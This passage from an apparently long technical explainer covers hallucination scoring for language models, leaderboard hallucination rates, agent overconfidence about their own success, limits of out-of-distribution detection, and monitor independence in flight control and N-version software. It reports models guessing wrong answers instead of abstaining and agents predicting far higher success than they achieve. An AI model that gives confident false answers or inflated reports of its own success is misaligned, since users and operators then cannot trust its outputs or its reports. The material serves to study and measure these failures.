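| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in both columns. The penalty for a wrong answer also changes which threshold scores highest for the 1,000 blades. Without a penalty, labelling every blade scores highest, with 850 points. With a penalty of 3, the 70% threshold scores highest, with 576, and labelling every blade scores 400. With a penalty of 9, the 90% threshold scores highest, with 400, and labelling every blade scores −500.

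*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, though, the safeguard had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

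The experiment compared ways of scoring finished models and did not train a model under the new rule, so it cannot show that changing the tests would make future models guess less. The results also suggest that incentives are only part of the problem. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the prompt stated the rule, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, which points to poor estimates of their own accuracy as well as a habit of guessing.

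A single penalty also treats all errors alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for a lift. Their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and requests for more information, and do not fit a biography with forty true statements and one false one well.

### Leading models in late 2026

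*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures how well current models abstain. The original version has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. The models cannot search the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

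The test's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, which differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. The calculation excludes lucky guesses because they count as correct, and it treats wrong answers given with high confidence as guesses.

The firm behind the test, Artificial Analysis, released version 1.1 in October 2026, with harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for several leading models on the new version. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the last column follow from the published scores:

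| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The leading models therefore guessed wrongly on 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly.

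More capable models did not have lower hallucination rates. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second both in factual accuracy and in Artificial Analysis' overall index of ability, ahead of both Gemini models. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, versions of Claude took the top three places for accuracy in the autumn, while the two Gemini models and Command A+ had the three lowest hallucination rates. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern a year earlier. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%.

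Knowing many facts and recognizing gaps in that knowledge are different abilities, and developers can improve either one without the other. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate on the older version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. It then rose again with GPT-6.2. Google's rate rose from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon, while accuracy rose by 10 points.

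The rate's definition also puts knowledgeable models at a disadvantage. A model with 90 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a rate of 50%. One with 40 correct answers, 6 wrong ones and 54 abstentions has a rate of 10%, even though it makes more errors and answers far fewer questions. A very knowledgeable model may also have partial knowledge of the questions it still gets wrong, which would make its wrong answers harder to distinguish from right ones.

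A buyer therefore needs both columns. Per 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gives about 7 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one.

A low rate can also come from abstaining too readily. A model that never answered would have a rate of zero, and its net score on the test (correct minus incorrect answers) would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures both unnecessary abstention and failure to abstain in small open models. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did well on both measures, abstaining on 94% of the questions where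 it should have and on 4% of those it should have answered.

Kalai and colleagues worried that tests of hallucination rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers care about. That has begun to change. In the main index from Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate on it for another 5%. Even the smaller weight can discourage guessing. If a model with 60 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 36 abstentions guessed on 10 of those 36 and got 2 right, it would gain 0.2 index points for accuracy but lose about 1.1 because its hallucination rate would rise from 10% to 32%. The firm's separate index for decision models also includes an established exam, modified to let models decline to answer, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

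### Agents that predict their own success

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with many steps, such as editing and testing a program. An agent's operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, preferably before assigning it. Confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether it will. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and no error is repaired, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time.

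*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their own success at programming tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. On tasks with many steps, several of the strongest models became more overconfident as they worked, even though evidence of their own progress should have helped them. Some, but not all, models made better decisions about which tasks to accept after seeing a record of their earlier failures.

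In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the probability of success before, during and after the work. Some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, gave the best calibration.

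An operator can correct a constant bias by recording an agent's estimates and how its tasks turn out. If tasks that the agent gives a 77% chance of success succeed 22% of the time, 22% is the better forecast for the next similar task. The record must cover completed tasks of the same kind, which accumulate slowly when each takes days. A new version of the model can also make the record obsolete.

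## Recognizing inputs unlike the training data

A record of past answers is a poor guide to a case unlike those it covers. Suppose the turbine-blade classifier receives a photograph of a blade with a lightning burn. Its only labels are sound, cracked and corroded, so every answer it can give is wrong, yet the softmax still gives the three labels probabilities that add up to 100%. The photograph is an out-of-distribution input, meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. An out-of-distribution detector has to recognize such inputs one at a time, usually after training only on familiar examples.

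Researchers call a new kind of thing, such as the lightning burn, a semantic shift. A familiar thing under new conditions, such as a cracked blade in a dim hangar, is a covariate shift, and the classifier may still label it correctly. Inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. The burn is a near case because the rest of the picture looks like the training photographs, while a picture of a dog is a far case. A rare input can still come from the same source as the training data. If one training blade in 10,000 had a bent tip, another bent tip would be unusual but not necessarily foreign.

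### Scores for unfamiliarity

Most detectors calculate a single score for each input. These are the main choices, written so that a higher value is more suspicious:

| Score | Formula | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max *p*ₖ | The classifier's probabilities |
| Energy | −ln Σ e^(*z*ₖ) | The class scores before the softmax |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value over classes *c* of (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c) | Distance from the average features of each class |
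| Nearest neighbours | ‖*f* − *f*₍ₘ₎‖ | Distance to the *m*th closest training example |
| Likelihood | −ln *p*(*x*) | A separate model of the inputs themselves |

The top probability and the energy score can disagree. A photograph with class scores of 4, 2 and 1 has a top probability of 84% and an energy of −4.17. A second photograph with scores of 1, −1 and −2 also has a top probability of 84%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, but its energy is higher, at −1.17. The second photograph matches every class less well, which changes the energy but not the top probability. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the energy score often separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones better for this reason.

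The next two scores use features, the numbers the network calculates just before its class scores. In the Mahalanobis formula, *f* is the new input's list of features, *μ*_c is the average list for class *c*, and *S* describes how the features normally scatter. If two unrelated features have typical scatters of 1 and 3, a photograph 3 units from the class average scores 9 when the deviation is in the first feature and only 1 when it is in the second.

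Nearest-neighbour detectors don't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average, but they have to store the training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) measure the distance between class scores instead of between features.

### Results for near and far cases

Researchers usually report the AUROC and the share of foreign inputs that a detector misses when its threshold falsely flags 5% of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured these misses for 14 image classifiers trained or adapted to recognize the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. ImageNet-OOD contains photographs of other classes from a larger version of the same collection, so it is a fairly near case. Textures contains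 close-ups of patterns, which are further away. The table gives the misses for an older network and for a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data:

| Network and score | ImageNet-OOD missed | Textures missed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax probability | 77% | 66% |
| ResNet-50, best of four output scores | 77% | 52% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2, maximum softmax probability | 56% | 48% |
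| ViT-G/14 DINOv2, best of four output scores | 45% | 33% |

The "best of four" rows overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because an engineer would have to choose the score before knowing which foreign images will arrive. Maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of foreign images across all 14 classifiers and three foreign collections.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) got better results from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, by combining evidence from several layers instead of using only the last. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the method reduced the average miss rate on four collections, most of them far from ImageNet, from 46% to 29%. Its miss rates ranged from 12% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, to 39% on Textures. The average AUROC was 0.93, so a detector with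 a high AUROC can still miss more than a quarter of foreign inputs at a realistic threshold.

Inputs far from the training data are also easier to recognize than near ones when the training set is small. Raina and Schmah trained classifiers on 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their best method had an AUROC of 0.98 for Textures but 0.85 for CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes.

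### Features learned for another purpose

Li and colleagues argue that better scores will not close this gap, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. High uncertainty means that the classifier cannot determine which of its labels applies, and a large feature distance means that the input produced unusual features, but neither necessarily means that the input came from outside the training distribution.

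In one demonstration, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy on them. When it was then given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, since nothing in training had required the network to tell the two animals apart. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

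A person can easily tell a dog from a cat, so the pictures contained the necessary information. The network's features had lost it, so no score calculated from them could recover it.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features of larger networks retain. They trained an oracle, a simple linear classifier, on features that four ImageNet classifiers produced for both familiar and foreign images. A real detector would not have the foreign examples, but the oracle still could not cleanly separate familiar from foreign when tested on new images from the harder collections. With the largest network they later tested, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect.

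Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can divide the features only with a flat boundary, and a curved one might do better. The real detectors did worse than the oracle, so they also missed usable information in the features. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those combinations again required foreign examples, and the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other collections.

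A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones, so uncertainty is an unreliable way to detect inputs unlike the training data. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a classifier trained on them is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks with high confidence.

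Ensembles and related methods do not remove the problem. They measure uncertainty about the model itself, and this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not inputs unlike the training data exist. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, detection of such inputs got worse with more training data.

### What a single score leaves out

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a more general limit, which applies even to a detector with perfect knowledge of the familiar data. They assume that the detector's score loses information, so different inputs can get the same score. For any such score, some distribution of unfamiliar inputs produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. The detector then flags the same share of both at every threshold, which is no better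 than guessing.

One of their examples works with two measurements. Suppose an engineer records the brightness and contrast of each photograph, scaled so that both are independent and normally distributed around zero. Their joint density depends only on the distance from the centre:

*p*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2)

Now a faulty camera reverses the sign of the contrast whenever it differs from the sign of the brightness. Bright photographs then always have high contrast and dark ones low contrast, so half of the familiar combinations never occur. But reversing a sign doesn't change *x*₂², so every photograph keeps the same density score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

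A score that flags photographs whose two signs match could detect this fault. It would flag every foreign photograph and half of the familiar ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. But it would miss a fault that doubled both measurements, which the density would often detect. Improving a score for one foreign distribution can therefore weaken it for another.

The result applies to inputs judged one at a time. Each photograph from the faulty camera could have come from a healthy one, but 20 in a row with matching signs would occur by chance only about once in a million. A monitor that examines batches can detect faults that no single photograph reveals, if the operator can wait for the batch.

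Jaziri and colleagues extend the proof to show that several foreign distributions can produce the same scores. In their tests, common detectors could usually separate foreign pictures from CIFAR-10, but the detectors' scores were much less useful for identifying the kind of shift. The kind of shift matters because an engineer might clean a noisy image, discard a corrupted one, or collect new training data for an unfamiliar object. Their method takes many measurements while a generative model removes noise from the image. It identifies the kind of shift better, but the proof still applies if the measurements together lose information.

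### When detection is learnable

Zhang and colleagues choose the foreign distribution after fixing the score. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead ask when a method trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible performance. They call detection learnable if

E[*R*(*A*(*S*)) − min *R*(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*), with ε(*n*) → 0.

*S* is a sample of *n* familiar examples, and *A*(*S*) is the detector the method builds from them. *R* is a detector's average error on a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs, where mislabeling a familiar input also counts as an error. Min *R*(*h*) is the lowest error of any detector in the permitted class. The same bound ε(*n*) must hold for every combination of familiar and foreign data the engineer wants to cover.

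If that includes every possible combination, detection is not learnable. To see one reason, suppose that 20% of familiar photographs and 50% of foreign ones have the same blurred appearance, and that the detector must treat all blurred photographs alike.

| Foreign share of all inputs | Errors from accepting blurred photographs | Errors from rejecting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 10% |

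Some inputs could be either familiar or foreign. A detector should accept them if foreign inputs are rare and reject them if foreign inputs are common. But the familiar training examples are the same in both cases, so no number of them shows which rule is better. Measuring performance by AUROC removes the dependence on the share of foreign inputs, but Fang and colleagues prove that even then no learning method works for every possible foreign distribution.

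Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. This can happen when the detectors have limited complexity and can accept infinitely many different inputs as familiar. The training examples leave gaps, and foreign inputs may lie in any of them.

Two sets of conditions make detection learnable. In the first, familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but this helps little in practice because the number is so large. For colour photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, it has more than 72,000 digits.

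Under the second, more useful condition, there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each one a single detector is nearly the best both at recognizing familiar inputs and at rejecting every foreign distribution that could arrive. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility. It is plausible when foreign images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, which fits the better results for inputs far from the training data. They conclude that engineers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

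The negative results depend partly on requiring a single bound on the number of examples needed across all cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that several of them become positive if that number may vary from case to case. An engineer would still not know in advance how many examples a particular case requires.

### Why foreign images can look more likely

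A low likelihood under a generative model can reveal an input unlike the training data, but some such inputs get a high likelihood. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) tests this with a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Likelihood separated the clothing from random noise and from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 1.000. For handwritten digits, the AUROC was 0.165, because the model usually gave them a higher likelihood than the clothing. Reversing the score would raise that figure to 0.835 but reduce the AUROC for noise to zero.

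In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trace the same problem in normalizing flows, a family of generative models, to the relations the models learn between neighbouring pixels. These relations are similar in many kinds of picture.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain it by splitting the average log-likelihood of foreign images into two parts:

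average ln *p*(*x*) = −KL(*q*‖*p*) − *H*(*q*)

Here *q* is the distribution of the foreign images. The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits them, and the entropy *H* measures how varied they are. Suppose the clothing pictures have an entropy of 100 and the model fits them perfectly, so their average log-likelihood is −100. If the digits have an entropy of 40 and a misfit of 30, their average log-likelihood is −70. The digits have the higher likelihood because they are less varied, even though the model fits them worse.

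Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the model or in the use of likelihood. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that the most probable inputs may not be typical ones. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, a run of 100 heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. But there are so many of those sequences that getting one of them is far more likely than getting 100 heads. On this view, a detector should flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood.

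Zhang and colleagues reply that the typical set is an arbitrary standard. Replacing one 75-head sequence in the set with the run of 100 heads keeps the set the same size and raises its total probability. They also doubt that house numbers, to which models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high probability, would ever appear among CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, even in an infinite sample. If they never would, their true probability is zero and the model is wrong.

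A tiny error would be enough to make a model rate foreign images as more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 100 foreign ones. If a model wrongly spreads 0.01% of its probability evenly across the foreign images, each becomes slightly more likely than each familiar one. The model would still generate familiar images 99.99% of the time, so its output would not reveal the error. This explanation is persuasive for house numbers and clothing, although nobody can check the true probability of a photograph.

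A perfect model would detect every foreign input that never overlaps with the familiar data, because its density would be zero there. When the two overlap, it can do worse than an inaccurate model. The probability that an input is foreign depends on the ratio

*p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x* | familiar),

and a perfect model of the familiar data provides only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and foreign ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density is equally suspicious of high and low values, and its AUROC is 0.86. Simply treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92. But if the foreign values were centred on −2, the simple rule would score 0.08 and the density would still score 0.86.

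Density also depends on the measurement scale. If crack lengths are evenly spread between 1 and 10 mm, the density is the same at every length in that range. Recording the logarithm of the length instead makes the density at 10 mm ten times the density at 1 mm, although the cracks are unchanged.

The level of detail in a model of the training data also affects which inputs it flags as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats overall, each dog breed is on average 100 times as rare as each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies will therefore treat a typical dog as 100 times as suspicious as a typical cat, although both are familiar. A model of only how common dogs and cats are would be better suited to detecting other animals or objects. The familiar data alone cannot determine which differences should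 count as foreign, so someone has to decide.

### Drift or contamination

Familiar data also change over time, so engineers may want to adjust the detector while it is in use. Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that unlabelled inputs may not show which adjustment is right.

Suppose a detector's threshold falsely flags 10% of familiar photographs, the highest rate the operator will tolerate. Then 145 of the next 1,000 photographs pass the threshold instead of the expected 100. There are two possible explanations:

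- *Contamination.* The batch contains 950 familiar photographs, 95 of which pass the threshold, and 50 foreign ones, all of which pass it.
- *Drift.* All 1,000 photographs are familiar, but a harmless change such as dimmer lighting has raised some of their scores.

The theorem assumes that the scores of the foreign photographs are spread in the same way as those of familiar photographs above the threshold. The complete set of scores then looks the same under both explanations. To keep false alarms at 10% in case of drift, the detector may flag only 100 of the 145. If the cause is really contamination, it will catch on average only 100/145 of the foreign photographs, or 69%. In general, the limit is

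κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)),

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the foreign share. With α at 10%, the limit is 92% when 1% of inputs are foreign and 53% when 10% are.

This limits what a method can guarantee in the worst case. A detector can catch a larger share of foreign inputs if their scores are more extreme than those of familiar inputs. Labeling a few inputs also helps. If contamination were the cause, a mechanic who checked ten of the 145 photographs at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding no foreign ones.

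Balachandran also tested detection without labels in 96 combinations of image, text and document data. Fixed thresholds set on the training data gave false alarms on 19.4% of familiar inputs instead of 10%. Some adaptive detectors did worse. These detectors store the most suspicious inputs as examples of foreign data and compare later inputs with them. When foreign inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, the detectors kept storing familiar inputs between bursts, until more than 90% of their "foreign" examples were familiar. Their AUROC fell by 0.163 on average, and by 0.114 in a repeat with new random samples.

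A more cautious method corrected the threshold for possible contamination instead of trying to identify the foreign inputs. On the data with noticeable drift, its false alarm rate averaged 4.2%. At the median, it caught 67% as many foreign inputs as a threshold set with correct labels would have.

### Narrower inputs, broader training or a different target

The impossibility proofs allow for inputs unlike the training data that a real system may never receive. A camera fixed above an inspection bench will photograph blades, tools and hands, but probably no house numbers. The engineer can collect examples of the unfamiliar objects the camera is likely to see and add an "anything else" class to the classifier, which brings the task closer to ordinary classification.

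Li and colleagues tested such a class on a network that had to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Restricting the inputs therefore helps if the engineer can list the unfamiliar ones that can still occur. On the inspection bench, the restriction mainly removes far cases such as dogs. A new type of damage is a near case that can still occur, and it is probably more important to detect.

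Auxiliary examples can also train the classifier to be uncertain. In outlier exposure, the engineer adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = error on familiar examples + λ × distance from equal probabilities on outliers

λ sets the weight of the second term. With three labels, the network learns to assign each label a probability of about 33% when the input is an outlier. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this training improved detection for most collections of new objects, but not for handwritten digits, which differed greatly from the outliers used in training. It also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. An airline using this method might detect more lightning burns but get less accurate answers in a dim hangar.

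The evidence for large pretrained models is stronger. They learn from many more kinds of image, so their features preserve more distinctions. The largest network in the earlier table missed far fewer near cases than the older one, though it still missed at least 45% of them. Newer models are not always better. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that their method helped two newer relatives of CLIP less reliably than it helped CLIP.

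Pretraining can also make a benchmark easier than real use. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, the networks that did best on ImageNet-OOD had trained on the larger collection from which the benchmark's pictures come. Their detection improved sharply, while their accuracy on the familiar classes barely changed. Although the pictures were outside the final task, the networks had already encountered them in pretraining. They would not have that advantage with a truly new type of damage.

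Another reply is that foreignness is the wrong target, because the operator mainly needs to know whether the answer is wrong. Consider 1,000 blade photographs:

| Photographs | Number | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar damage, normal light | 900 | 45 |
| Familiar damage, dim light | 80 | 8 |
| New type of damage | 20 | 20 |

A perfect detector of inputs unlike the training data would flag the last 100 photographs, catching 28 of the 73 errors and sending 72 correct answers for inspection. Some apparent failures of detection would not count against a monitor designed to catch errors instead. For example, uncertainty about a photograph with several objects is a reasonable warning that the label may be wrong.

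One of Li and colleagues' language tests illustrates the same point, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on its usual mixture of texts. When they gave it sentence pairs based on image captions, maximum softmax probability failed to flag 96% of them. But the task was the same, so many of the model's answers may have been correct and needed no warning.

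Li and colleagues recommend that engineers often aim for a classifier that works under mild changes instead of one that only flags them. For new types of object, however, predicting errors is no easier than detecting foreign inputs, because every label is wrong and the two targets cover the same cases. The classifier's probabilities are also least trustworthy for these objects, because it has no training examples of them. A monitor that relied on the car-and-truck network's confidence would have missed many of the dogs, whether it was meant to detect foreign inputs or errors.

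## Keeping the monitor independent of what it judges

The car-and-truck network's confidence was a poor monitor because it came from the same features as the network's answers. A monitor that shares inputs, code, training data or assumptions with the system it monitors tends to fail when the system does, and its overall error rate may not reveal this. Suppose a system fails on 10 of 1,000 cases and its monitor misjudges 10 cases, so the monitor is right 99% of the time. The monitor catches every failure and gives 10 false alarms if its mistakes fall on other cases, but misses every failure if they fall on the same ones.

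Engineers should therefore measure how often the monitor misses on the cases where the system fails. Such cases may be too rare to measure, so engineers also need to look for anything that could disable both:

| What the two share | How they fail together | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Both act on the same false reading | Trace every input to its source, then feed in a false value |
| Power, processor or memory | One fault stops both | Cut each supply and stop each processor in turn |
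| Code, libraries or compiler | The same bug affects both | Compare the full lists of software components |
| Specification | Both correctly carry out a wrong requirement | Have someone else derive test cases from the task itself |
| Training data | Both lack the same kinds of case | Compare the sources, and count errors on the same test cases |
| Assumptions | Both rely on something that is no longer true | Write each one down and test the monitor where it is false |

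### Two channels in one computer

Many flight control computers have a command channel and a monitoring channel. The command channel calculates a position for a control surface and sends the order. The monitoring channel calculates the position separately, on its own processor. If the results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

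Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe how the Airbus A310 uses two different programs to control its slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for slow flight. The system disconnects if the programs' outputs disagree for too long, and the crew can land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turns the signals red. An aircraft's elevator is harder to protect this way, because the aircraft still needs pitch control after a disagreement.

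Comparing two channels catches a random fault in one of them, but not a bug when both run the same program on the same inputs, because both then calculate the same wrong position. On Qantas flight 72, control passed to another computer, which had the same flaw.

### A weakness shared by a fleet

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. According to preliminary data in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the pitch-down lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs). The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the investigators' records.

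JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the source and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. But if the weakness was in the software, a replacement with the same software would have it too. On 28 November, European and American regulators ordered airlines to remove the L104 software standard from affected aircraft before their next flight. Airbus said about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and fewer than 100 still needed the work by 1 December, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. The headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the suspect update as designed to protect against loss of control.

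The cause is less certain. Airbus (2025) said its analysis showed that intense solar radiation may corrupt data the flight controls need. A high-energy particle can do this by flipping a bit in a computer's memory. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, reports that Airbus reached this explanation by ruling out every other scenario in a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. The centre notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress that day and considers a cosmic ray more plausible. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

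Redundant channels should normally outvote a flipped bit. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check, but calls this a guess. Daniels also describes a software defence from the A380's landing gear. The program kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. This makes the copies less likely to fail alike. If a fault set all three to zero, for example, the two ordinary copies would still agree, but the third would not match them once its bits were inverted back.

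If a particle did cause the JetBlue event, it struck one computer by chance. But thousands of aircraft had the same software weakness, and a solar storm can raise the risk for many of them within the same few hours. During a storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its normal level.

### Writing the program more than once

Engineers can try to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently by having students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification. Each version had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran all 27 on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

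The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The published counts also show what this would mean for a monitor:

| Average result | If failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
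| Tests on which at least two of 27 versions failed | 126 | 1,255 |
| Share of one version's failures that a second version shared | 0.05% | 1.8% |
| Tests per million on which at least two of three versions failed | 1 | 37 |

A single version failed 702 tests on average, so a vote among three was still about 19 times as reliable. An engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have expected an improvement of more than 600 times.

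Some pairs were also much worse than the averages. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those tests too. Either program would have been a poor check on the other, even though their authors worked on opposite sides of the country.

Some of the shared faults were easy mistakes for a capable programmer to make. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

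Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the versions came from a casual classroom process, and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They added that failures in a NASA experiment with 20 versions were not independent either.

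The critics also cited a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the study counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. In their own experiment, programs often failed on the same input because of faults that seemed unrelated.

Another objection is stronger for monitors. Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a correct majority has failed anyway, since it cannot supply the correct answer. That is a good reply about voting, but a monitor only has to signal a problem, and it would do so if two versions gave different wrong outputs. The 1.8% in the table is therefore an upper limit on the average share of failures that a comparison of two versions would miss.

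The experiment used small programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to that problem. They did not call N-version programming useless, but they objected to reliability calculations that assume independence without evidence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the reliability the most critical systems need. To show with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a joint failure, or 340,000 years on one computer.

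### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

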